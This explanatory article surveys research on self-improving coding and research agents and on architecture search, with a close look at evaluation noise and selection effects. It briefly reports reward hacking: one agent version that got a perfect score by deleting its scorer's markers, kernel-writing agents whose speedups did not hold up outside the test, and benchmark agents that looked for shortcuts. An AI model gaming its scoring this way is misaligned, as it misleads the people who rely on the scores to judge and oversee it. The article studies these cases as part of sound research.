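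The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks that had guided its selection, but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so those tasks were not noticeably easier. Some of the best agent's extra gain on them was probably luck or specialisation.

The variant without an archive also lacks selection for performance, since every working candidate replaces its parent, however badly it scores. Its result therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping old versions. The variant that always edits the best version does select for performance, and it closes well over half of the gap to the full system on SWE-bench. Choosing by score therefore seems to account for most of the gain, and branching from weaker versions for the rest. The evidence for this split is thin because SWE-bench runs are expensive. The full run cost about $22,000 and each of the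 two main comparison runs about $10,000. On Polyglot, three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the overall result there was repeatable.

Some of the improvements also helped on a different benchmark or with a different model. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness with that model. The harness from the Polyglot run raised the same model's Polyglot score only slightly, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

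These scores are from 2025 and used models that are now old. Ren, Rong and colleagues found in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) that the unmodified starting harness solved 64.0% of a selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. That is more than the best agent in the 2025 run solved, though the selections of tasks may differ.

### How coarse is a score on 60 tasks?

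If an agent solves a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is 15.8 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. On 60 tasks, the agent will usually score between 37% and 63%. If two agents have true rates of 40% and 45% and their errors are independent, the weaker agent will get the higher score on 60 tasks about a quarter of the time.

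The errors in the candidates' scores are not quite independent, because every candidate faces the same 60 tasks and an easy selection helps them all. The ranking of two versions depends on the tasks where their results differ. In the public SWE-bench logs that He analysed, a typical edit fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6 of the 58 that parent and child had both attempted. If each of those 13 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference in score would have a standard deviation of √13 tasks, or 6.2 percentage points. The average measured change was only +1.1 points. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether an edit made the agent better at programming in general.

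Even an unchanged agent gets different scores when it repeats the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the model's randomness to zero did not eliminate the variation. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a score on 60 tasks should have a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark.

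The formula also assumes a random sample, but the 60 SWE-bench tasks all came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and Sphinx. The set of 200 added only one more project, and about three-quarters of its tasks came from Django. Using more tasks from the same projects reduces the random error but doesn't measure how the agent would do on the other nine.

The archive limits the damage from a bad ranking, since a good version with an unlucky score can still become a parent later. It does not help with the final choice, where picking the highest score favours versions that scored well by luck. Some later systems correct for this statistically.

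### What the selection was choosing from

An analysis of 145 edits from six runs found no sign that reading the log of a failed task helps the system fix that task in particular. The system picks the task at random from those that the parent, the version being edited, failed. If the log steers the edit, the child, the edited version, should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. It solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time. The test had a good chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points or more, but it could easily have missed a small one. It also cannot rule out that the logs led to general improvements, which the instructions to o1 asked for.

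He then simulated the SWE-bench run with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help. Their effects on the score were real and varied about as much as in the logs, but averaged zero. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the actual run. Without an archive, the simulation reached 24% and the actual run 23%. The simulation took its settings from the same runs it reproduces, so it shows only that undirected edits would have been enough. The improvement would still be real, as it is when evolution selects among undirected changes.

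Newer models may propose better edits. Ren and colleagues' system, ELITE, makes seven separate edits to the same parent agent. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the starting agent solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. Six of the first seven edits raised this to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other lowered it to 3.3%.

When most edits help, a system can work with very little testing. ELITE never uses task scores. The language model reads the seven edited programs, picks out changes that work together and combines them into a single candidate. ELITE accepts the candidate if it loads, runs and uses its tools correctly. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with a new run of the Darwin Gödel Machine that selected programs by their scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The figures are averages of three runs, and neither system had access to the other two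 benchmarks while modifying itself.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The 26.7-point rise is too large to be sampling error, and it held up when Ren and colleagues retested the finished agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine had become better at those 60 tasks, but not at the other two benchmarks. More runs on the same tasks would have confirmed the gain without showing that it was limited to them. The specialisation was weaker in a single run with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, in which the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 48.0% to 54.0% and the Polyglot score stayed at 50.0%.

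Without its basic checks, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks catch broken programs but not programs that run and perform poorly. In the run that Ren and colleagues followed in detail, two accepted changes made the agent worse.

### The assumption that better coders are better self-improvers

Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. Their central assumption is that a higher benchmark score means greater coding ability, and that greater coding ability means greater ability to self-improve. Sakana AI, the company that developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, treats this assumption as established in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, its summary of the work. If the assumption holds, a single score can measure both how well a version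 codes and how well it will build the next version.

The comparison with a fixed editor gives the assumption some support. When the starting agent made every edit, progress on SWE-bench stopped at 39.0%. In that setup, 32.5% of the candidates could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when each version edited itself. But a method can produce more candidates that run without producing better ones, and He found no sign that higher-scoring parents made more valuable edits. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that in STOP, too, an improver that does better on its tasks need not be better at improving itself.

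The assumption also covers only part of the loop. The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not its model's weights, the rules for the archive or the formula for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because evolving it too would have needed far more computation. The model o1 diagnosed failures, using instructions that were also fixed. A version could therefore get better at carrying out a proposal, but not at deciding what to propose or which version to build on.

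The benchmark also stayed fixed, but its tests were not strictly hidden. When o1 wrote its proposals, its input included the same test code that would later score the candidate. Zhang and colleagues checked the edits and found no answers written into the code. However, in a side experiment with a different scoring function, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scorer relied on.

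## Whether a better performer is also a better improver

A candidate can score higher than its parent and still produce worse descendants, as in the earlier example of a coding agent whose patches raised its pass count but made its harness harder to edit. A tool that records which past edits failed might improve later edits without raising the current score. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually builds on versions that score well, so it would tend to favour the patches over the tool.

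### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge a version by what its descendants achieve. Their system also keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term from biology, and the agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is

CMP(a) = E[ highest U among the agents in a's clade when the search ends ]

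where U is an agent's true success rate on the benchmark. E averages over the ways in which the rest of the search might go, so CMP depends on the remaining budget and on how the system chooses which agents to modify.

Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the exact CMP is enough to run a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. In that setting, only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, and each modification uses one unit of a known budget, while proofs use none. The machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its child, and CMP gives the expected final result of each choice. The real system has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem does not guarantee that it chooses well.

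The estimate pools every test result in the clade:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in a's clade / all tests in a's clade

Here is an invented family of seven agents, each tested on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Own score | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 8/20 = 40% | 73/140 = 52% |
| B | A | 12/20 = 60% | 29/60 = 48% |
| C | A | 9/20 = 45% | 36/60 = 60% |
| D | B | 9/20 = 45% | 45% |
| E | B | 8/20 = 40% | 40% |
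| F | C | 13/20 = 65% | 65% |
| G | C | 14/20 = 70% | 70% |

B scores higher than C, but both of B's children are worse than B, and both of C's are much better than C. The estimate therefore ranks C above B. For an agent without children, the estimate uses only the agent's own results.

The system chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing promising options against poorly tested ones. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

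Beta( τ(1 + passes in the clade), τ(1 + failures in the clade) )

and modifies the agent with the highest number. The distribution centres near the pass rate and narrows as results accumulate, so a clade with few tests still gets an occasional high draw. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choices less random towards the end. In the example, C's draw beats B's about 90% of the time at first and about 96% once half the budget is gone. If the draws used only each agent's own results, B would beat C about 83% of the time at the start.

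A second draw, based on each agent's own results, chooses the next agent to test on a single task. An agent that fails its first few tasks therefore uses little of the budget. The strongest agents get the most tests and so count most in the pooled rate, which moves that rate from a plain average towards the best score in the clade. The system adds a new agent whenever the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

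### How well an agent's own score predicts its descendants

Wang and colleagues checked the predictions on completed searches, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, separately, Polyglot. They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies its best version so far. They correlated each system's predictor for an agent with the highest score among that agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself.

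| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled clade score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The pooled score would have had an unfair advantage if it had included the descendant it was meant to predict. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues therefore removed from it the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. In the example, C's pooled score can use only F's 65% to predict G's 70%.

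An agent's own score accounted for only 7% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score (the square of the correlation). Part of that weakness comes from noise in the scores, which lowers the correlation even if true coding ability predicts descendants' performance well. Pooling averages much of this noise away. The correlations also weight each prediction by the number of tests behind it. Without the weights, the clade score's lead shrinks on SWE-bench Verified, to 0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444, but grows on Polyglot. The experiment shows that a measured score is a poor guide to which agent to build on, though it is weaker evidence that skill at coding and skill at improving are different.

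Both systems started at 40.0% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computation was much clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on the 207 tasks that the search had never used. Such gains do not always transfer to other benchmarks. In another group's experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 60 Polyglot tasks to select an agent, which then scored 3.4 points lower than its starting version on SWE-bench Pro.

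### Separating the improver from the system it improves

CMP reflects both skill at coding and skill at improving, because descendants inherit their ancestor's code. A strong coder that makes mediocre edits can have a higher CMP than a weak coder that makes excellent ones. This is harmless when the aim is to find the best final agent, but it means that a higher CMP does not show that the system has become better at improving itself.

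*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that an ordinary run cannot show whether a better performer is also a better improver. Each improver works only on the version it came with, so the improver and its starting point change together. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from version X and 0.8 when it starts from version Y. If an early improver works on X and a later one works on Y, the later one will seem much better, even though the two are equally good. Shrinking gains are just as ambiguous, since the later improver may be better but have less left to improve.

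To check whether a new improver is better than the old one, researchers can run a swap test. They give both improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors on tasks that were not used for selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. One of those four, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), found that the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system's score, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.

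Many other studies compare a full run with one in which the improver stays fixed. This comparison measures the value of letting the improver change, but it does not directly compare an early improver with a later one, because the two runs soon reach different versions of the system. The value can be small. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the initial improver lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model.

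### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

*Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, lets the system edit its procedure for choosing changes, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent, the system's proposer, reads the archive and past results and can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The tests and the weights of the underlying language models stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

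To measure the ability to improve, Zhang, Zhao and their co-workers defined improvement@k. A meta agent M, which must stay unchanged, gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a starting one, and

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

A separate validation set determines which new agent counts as best. Freezing M ensures that the result reflects its present skill, not anything it might learn along the way.

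The researchers first ran the system on two tasks together, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. From each of five runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, counting gains for less the more generations they took. They then moved these hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

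| What moved to the new job | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial meta agent and task agent) | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng had not counted the original experiment as a swap test, because the task agent moved with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of the paper adds the two middle rows. Given the same starting task agent and the same 50 attempts, the evolved meta agent was far more productive than the initial one. Its code now included a record of how each generation had performed and a memory of which changes had worked, both useful for almost any job.

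The size of the difference is partly due to the starting point. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix that in 50 attempts. An improver that reliably fixes the format gains a lot at once, but that gain is weaker evidence that it can refine a system that already works. When the meta agent could also keep changing, runs that began with the initial hyperagent reached 0.610 after 200 rounds, and runs that began with a transferred one reached 0.640. This difference was not statistically significant, so the evolved improver may have sped up early progress without leading to a better result.

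Part of being a good improver is knowing what an edit will do before testing it. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added to Hyperagents a program that forecasts the result of a proposed edit on each task. If the forecast score is below the parent's, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit. The meta agent also rewrites the forecasting program, and in 19 of 28 comparisons the rewritten version predicted later results more accurately than the one in use.

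On 166 unseen coding tasks, the median gain was 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without. Some of this advantage came from extra computation. Averaged over the whole run, the best score so far was 46% higher with forecasts when both systems had the same number of rounds, but only 11% higher when both used the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

### AIDE²: public scores for the search, private scores for the decision

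Coding tests measure a skill needed for self-modification, but research also involves deciding what to try next. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected agents directly for research skill. They work for Weco AI, which sells a research agent of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the results. Their system, AIDE² (September 2026), has two loops.

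In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to improve. It edits the code, sees the public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers the language model and running the code. It then submits one solution of its choice, which receives a private score on data the agent has never seen. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for hard combinatorial puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents. An agent's grade is its average private score over several runs of each task.

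In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewritten version becomes the new incumbent only if its grade is higher. Because the budget is fixed, it cannot get a higher grade just by using more resources.

The split between public and private scores affected which changes survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. The split does not fully prevent overfitting, because the outer agent sees the private grades of earlier versions and could gradually fit its proposals to them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also used benchmarks from outside the loop.

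The main run took eight days, and the system accepted seven of 99 proposals. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a human-built agent that Weco had developed over two years. The number of accepted proposals is weak evidence by itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that keeps every new highest score would accept about 4.2 of 99 proposals even if none were better than the starting agent and the scores differed only by independent noise. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four proposals.

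Some of the rise in the grade may also have come from the scoring. One task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired a real fault, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

The outside benchmarks avoid these problems. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research tasks in existing codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task, which is unlike anything in the selection set, is to improve a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better throughout, and the ± figures are standard errors.

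| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

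The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, which was a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco agent. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent: it is large on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, but about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the two agents are level on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking but comes from one task with three runs per agent.

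Much of the improvement seems to come from using the budget better. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into most prompts. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. It also divided its effort among five styles of solution instead of always refining the current best. Another accepted change penalised suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside runs, they found it had never changed a choice. An acceptance rule that grades whole agents lets such ineffective changes through along with the useful ones.

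### Less reward hacking, without selecting for it

Selecting agents by score might have produced agents that were better at gaming scores. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with a task not used for selection, in which agents wrote faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel had seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but then lost over half of that speedup or crashed in the training program.

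The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built one. There were 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the number of cases fell from 21 to 12, three fewer than for the human-built agent. The definition also covers kernels that simply worked badly outside the test, so the agents may have become more careful engineers without becoming less inclined to exploit a score. One accepted change would encourage such care, because it added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise.

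### The ignition test

In the main run, Weco's human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, ran the outer loop throughout and proposed all 99 rewrites. The agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore shows that one research agent can improve another of similar design, but it does not show that the improved agent is better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each started by improving the step-47 agent and completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. Runs led by the evolved agent got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but results varied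 too much between runs for three of each to establish a difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that enough further runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

The evolved agent beat the human-built one by about 200 points on ALE-Bench but showed no such advantage at improving a research agent. That is a reason not to infer one skill from the other, although a test this small could have missed a useful difference. The human-built agent was also a demanding comparison. Comparing the step-47 agent with the simplified agent from the start of the run would have tested more directly whether skill at improving had grown, and that difference might have been easier to detect.

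### RSI Bench: skill at the work of building AI

A much broader test of research skill appeared in December 2026. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks that Scale AI assembled with about 60 researchers. They cover ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing architectures and building evaluators. An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. It can check its progress on a validation script, but a hidden test determines its score:

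score = (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect result, for a score of 71%. Results below the baseline get a negative score.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of 13 models, averaging 29.7% over three attempts at each task, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9%. The models made real progress on infrastructure and on training that refines an existing model, but none averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

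They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived, reasoning that an agent would at least have to be proficient at such tasks. The scores support the narrower conclusion that current agents improve some parts of AI development much more than others. A score of 29.7% does not mean that an agent does 29.7% of what a top researcher could, because the best possible result may be zero error, which is often unattainable. Self-improvement also does not require skill in every area, since AIDE² improved a harness without doing any pre-training.

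A high score would not establish self-improvement either. The agents work on separate problems rather than on themselves, so the benchmark measures a skill that self-improvement may need but does not test self-improvement itself. Its fixed baselines and budgets would still suit part of a swap test, because a developer could run an agent and its self-modified successor on the same 45 tasks and see which one improved the baselines more.

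## Architecture search: judging a design from cheap estimates

Developers can test an edited harness straight away, because the language model inside it already works. A new network architecture has to be trained first, and its true quality is clear only after full training, which can take weeks or months for a large model. Fully training every design in a search of a thousand would take too much compute, so the search ranks them using estimates that need less compute and fully trains only the top few. Its success depends on how closely the estimated ranking matches the ranking that full training would give.

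### Kendall's tau

Researchers usually measure that match with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of designs is concordant if both rankings put the same design ahead, and discordant if they disagree. For n designs without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here are four invented designs.

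| Design | Accuracy after a short run | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 91% |
| B | 60% | 94% |
| C | 57% | 93% |
| D | 51% | 88% |

The short run orders them A, B, C, D, but the final order is B, C, A, D. The short run gets A–B and A–C wrong and the other four pairs right, so

τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two-thirds here. A search that fully trains only the top-ranked design chooses A, which scores three points lower than B.

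Tau gives a mistake between two poor designs the same weight as a mistake between the two best. If the final order were A, D, B, C, tau would still be 0.33, but the search would have chosen the best design. *K-shot NAS* (2021) therefore also calculates tau using only pairs that match a strong design with a weak one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which ranks sets of training data instead of architectures, measures regret, which is how far the best of the top k choices falls short of the best available. In the table above, regret is three points if the search fully trains one design and zero if it fully trains two.

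### What the cheap estimates leave out

The most direct estimate comes from training each design for a short, fixed time and recording its loss or accuracy at the end. The search can save more computing time by stopping the weakest runs early. Suppose full training takes 64 hours. A search might train 64 designs for one hour each, continue the best 16 for three more hours, the best 4 for another 12, and the best one for another 48. This takes 208 hours instead of 4,096. But the search drops slow starters after the first hour, including any that would have finished first. *FairNAS* (2019) cites a method based on incomplete training whose average tau was only 0.474, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs of designs in the right order.

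A short run also favours training settings that suit short runs. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents search for training programs that reach a set quality with less time, less data or fewer weight updates, using 10-minute runs. They then retrained six of the winners for an hour alongside the original program. To match the quality each winner had reached after half an hour, the original needed considerably more time, data or updates, whichever that winner had been built to save. By the end of the hour, all six were behind the original. Some had lowered their learning rate, the size of each training step, to zero or near zero before the half-hour, so they could learn little more after that. The programs were built for speed rather than for quality after an hour, so the reversal does not mean the agents failed at their task, but it shows that the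 best design can depend on when the run stops.

Longer runs reduce this problem but leave less computation for other candidates. Twenty hours of processor time is enough for 60 runs of 20 minutes or 12 runs of 100 minutes.

A search can also train a small version of each design and compare the results, on the assumption that the order will hold at full size. This fails when a feature helps only small networks, or only large ones. Training settings matter too, because the best learning rate for one size may be wrong for another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* examines how the agreement between small and large models varies with the small model's learning rate. In *AutoData* (2026), however, an agent tested ways of selecting training text on a small GPT-2 model, and the methods it found also worked at several larger sizes.

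Weight sharing avoids training each design separately. The search trains one large network, often called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. To score a candidate, it tests that part alone, using the weights it already has. One training run can then score thousands of designs. However, the shared weights are a compromise between many designs, and a candidate may score well only because its parts happened to get more training. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) repeated the same procedure several times and found an average tau of less than 0.5 between the resulting rankings, so they cannot all be close to the true order.

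A learned predictor takes a description of a design, such as a list of its operations and the connections between them, and outputs an expected accuracy. Researchers train it on designs they have already trained in full. The version in *Contrastive Neural Architecture Search with Neural Architecture Comparators* (2021) compares two designs and predicts which will do better, since a search needs only the order. Predictions are quick, but collecting the training examples takes a lot of computation, and the predictor may be wrong about designs unlike those examples. A search for the highest predicted score tends to find such designs, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

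The estimates that use the least compute involve no training. According to *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), these "zero-cost" methods score a network from a single minibatch, a small group of training examples. A typical method takes seconds to pass the examples through a network with random weights and measure how strongly the loss would respond to changes in those weights. The score can identify a network that barely passes signals, but it gives little information about what the network will have learned after a million steps. It may also rise simply because a network is larger.

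### When random search did as well

By 2019, developers had built elaborate search methods on top of weight sharing. ENAS uses reinforcement learning to train a controller to choose which parts of the supernet to combine. DARTS gives each candidate operation a strength, adjusts the strengths by gradient descent, and keeps the strongest operations.

In a well-known comparison, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) replaced the search method with random choice. Random search that stopped weak runs early did at least as well as ENAS on a standard text task and a standard image task. Random search with shared weights did better still, and set a new record for architecture search on the text task. Weight sharing was therefore useful in these experiments, but ENAS's rule for choosing designs added little.

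Kaicheng Yu and co-workers also found that leading methods did about as well as random choice on average, and that sharing weights made the ranking of designs worse. *SGAS* (2019) compared the rankings from DARTS's search phase with those after training from scratch. Tau was 0.16 for one version of DARTS and −0.29 for the other, so the second version ranked only about 36% of pairs correctly.

The two findings about shared weights are compatible. A poor ranking that takes almost no compute can still help a search discard some bad designs among thousands, but it is too inaccurate for choosing between good ones. Random search may also have done well because people had already restricted the search to sensible components, so most random combinations were decent.

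NAS-Bench-201, the collection that *K-shot NAS* uses, records the trained performance of all 15,625 designs in a small search space, so researchers can now calculate tau for a new estimate without training the networks again. More recently, language models have begun to write new designs as program code instead of choosing from a fixed menu. No supernet can contain every design that a model might write, and a predictor trained on the old menu may be unable to represent the new ones. The recent searches described below therefore rely mainly on short runs and small models.

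### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, which Xu and colleagues first presented in 2025 as an "AlphaGo moment" for architecture discovery, searches for better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a design by human researchers.

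The system gives each candidate a fitness score:

fitness = ( σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + J ) / 3

Both improvements are relative to DeltaNet, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts them to values between 0 and 1. J is a language model's score, also between 0 and 1, for the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty.

The S-shaped function keeps one extreme result from dominating, but it also gives the judge more influence as designs improve. Raising both measured terms from 0.90 to 0.95 might take a substantial gain in performance and adds 0.033 to the fitness, while one extra point on the judge's ten-point scale adds 0.037. After about 900 experiments, the measured terms began to level off while the judge's scores kept rising. Xu and colleagues intended this to encourage more principled and varied designs. But the same pattern would appear if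 the system were learning what the judge liked, so the rising scores alone don't show that the designs became more principled or varied.

Designs had to pass tests at increasing sizes. The search discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably meant the network could see the text it was supposed to predict.

| Stage | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Designs tested | Designs that beat DeltaNet |
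|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Large-scale test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | 5 |

The best of the final five averaged 52.01% on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a stronger human design. Its gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points and scored below Mamba2. The average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the eight accuracy tests used in the search and 0.29 points on the six not used. These margins are small, and the averages have no error ranges.

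Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art, while *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a broader system, says the same 105 surpassed DeltaNet. That is a weaker claim if designs better than DeltaNet already exist.

The comparison also ignores differences in training speed and memory use. Every network trained on the same amount of text, but the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the time the finalists took, which might have removed much of their lead.

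### A search that matched computation

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, controlled for differences in computation per token by training the more demanding designs on fewer tokens. Sixteen agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra but with instructions from different scientific fields, tested 63 designs at 150 million weights. The score combined language modelling, common-sense questions and retrieval, which means finding a fact in a long text. The best design, CFDN, then beat its human-designed starting point, GDN2, in every category at 1.3 billion weights.

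The small test had picked a good design but was a poor guide to the size of its advantages.

| CFDN's lead over GDN2 | Retrieval | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test during the search, 150 million weights | +21.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Full test, 150 million weights | +4.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Full test, 1.3 billion weights | +0.4 points | +1.9 points |

The quick retrieval test checked whether the model gave high probability to the right continuation, while the full test required it to write an answer. Switching to written answers removed most of the apparent gain in retrieval, even before any increase in model size. A search that required a large retrieval gain would have chosen CFDN for the wrong reason.

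### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's small prototype, has a much simpler acceptance rule based only on bits per byte after a five-minute run. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 changes, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

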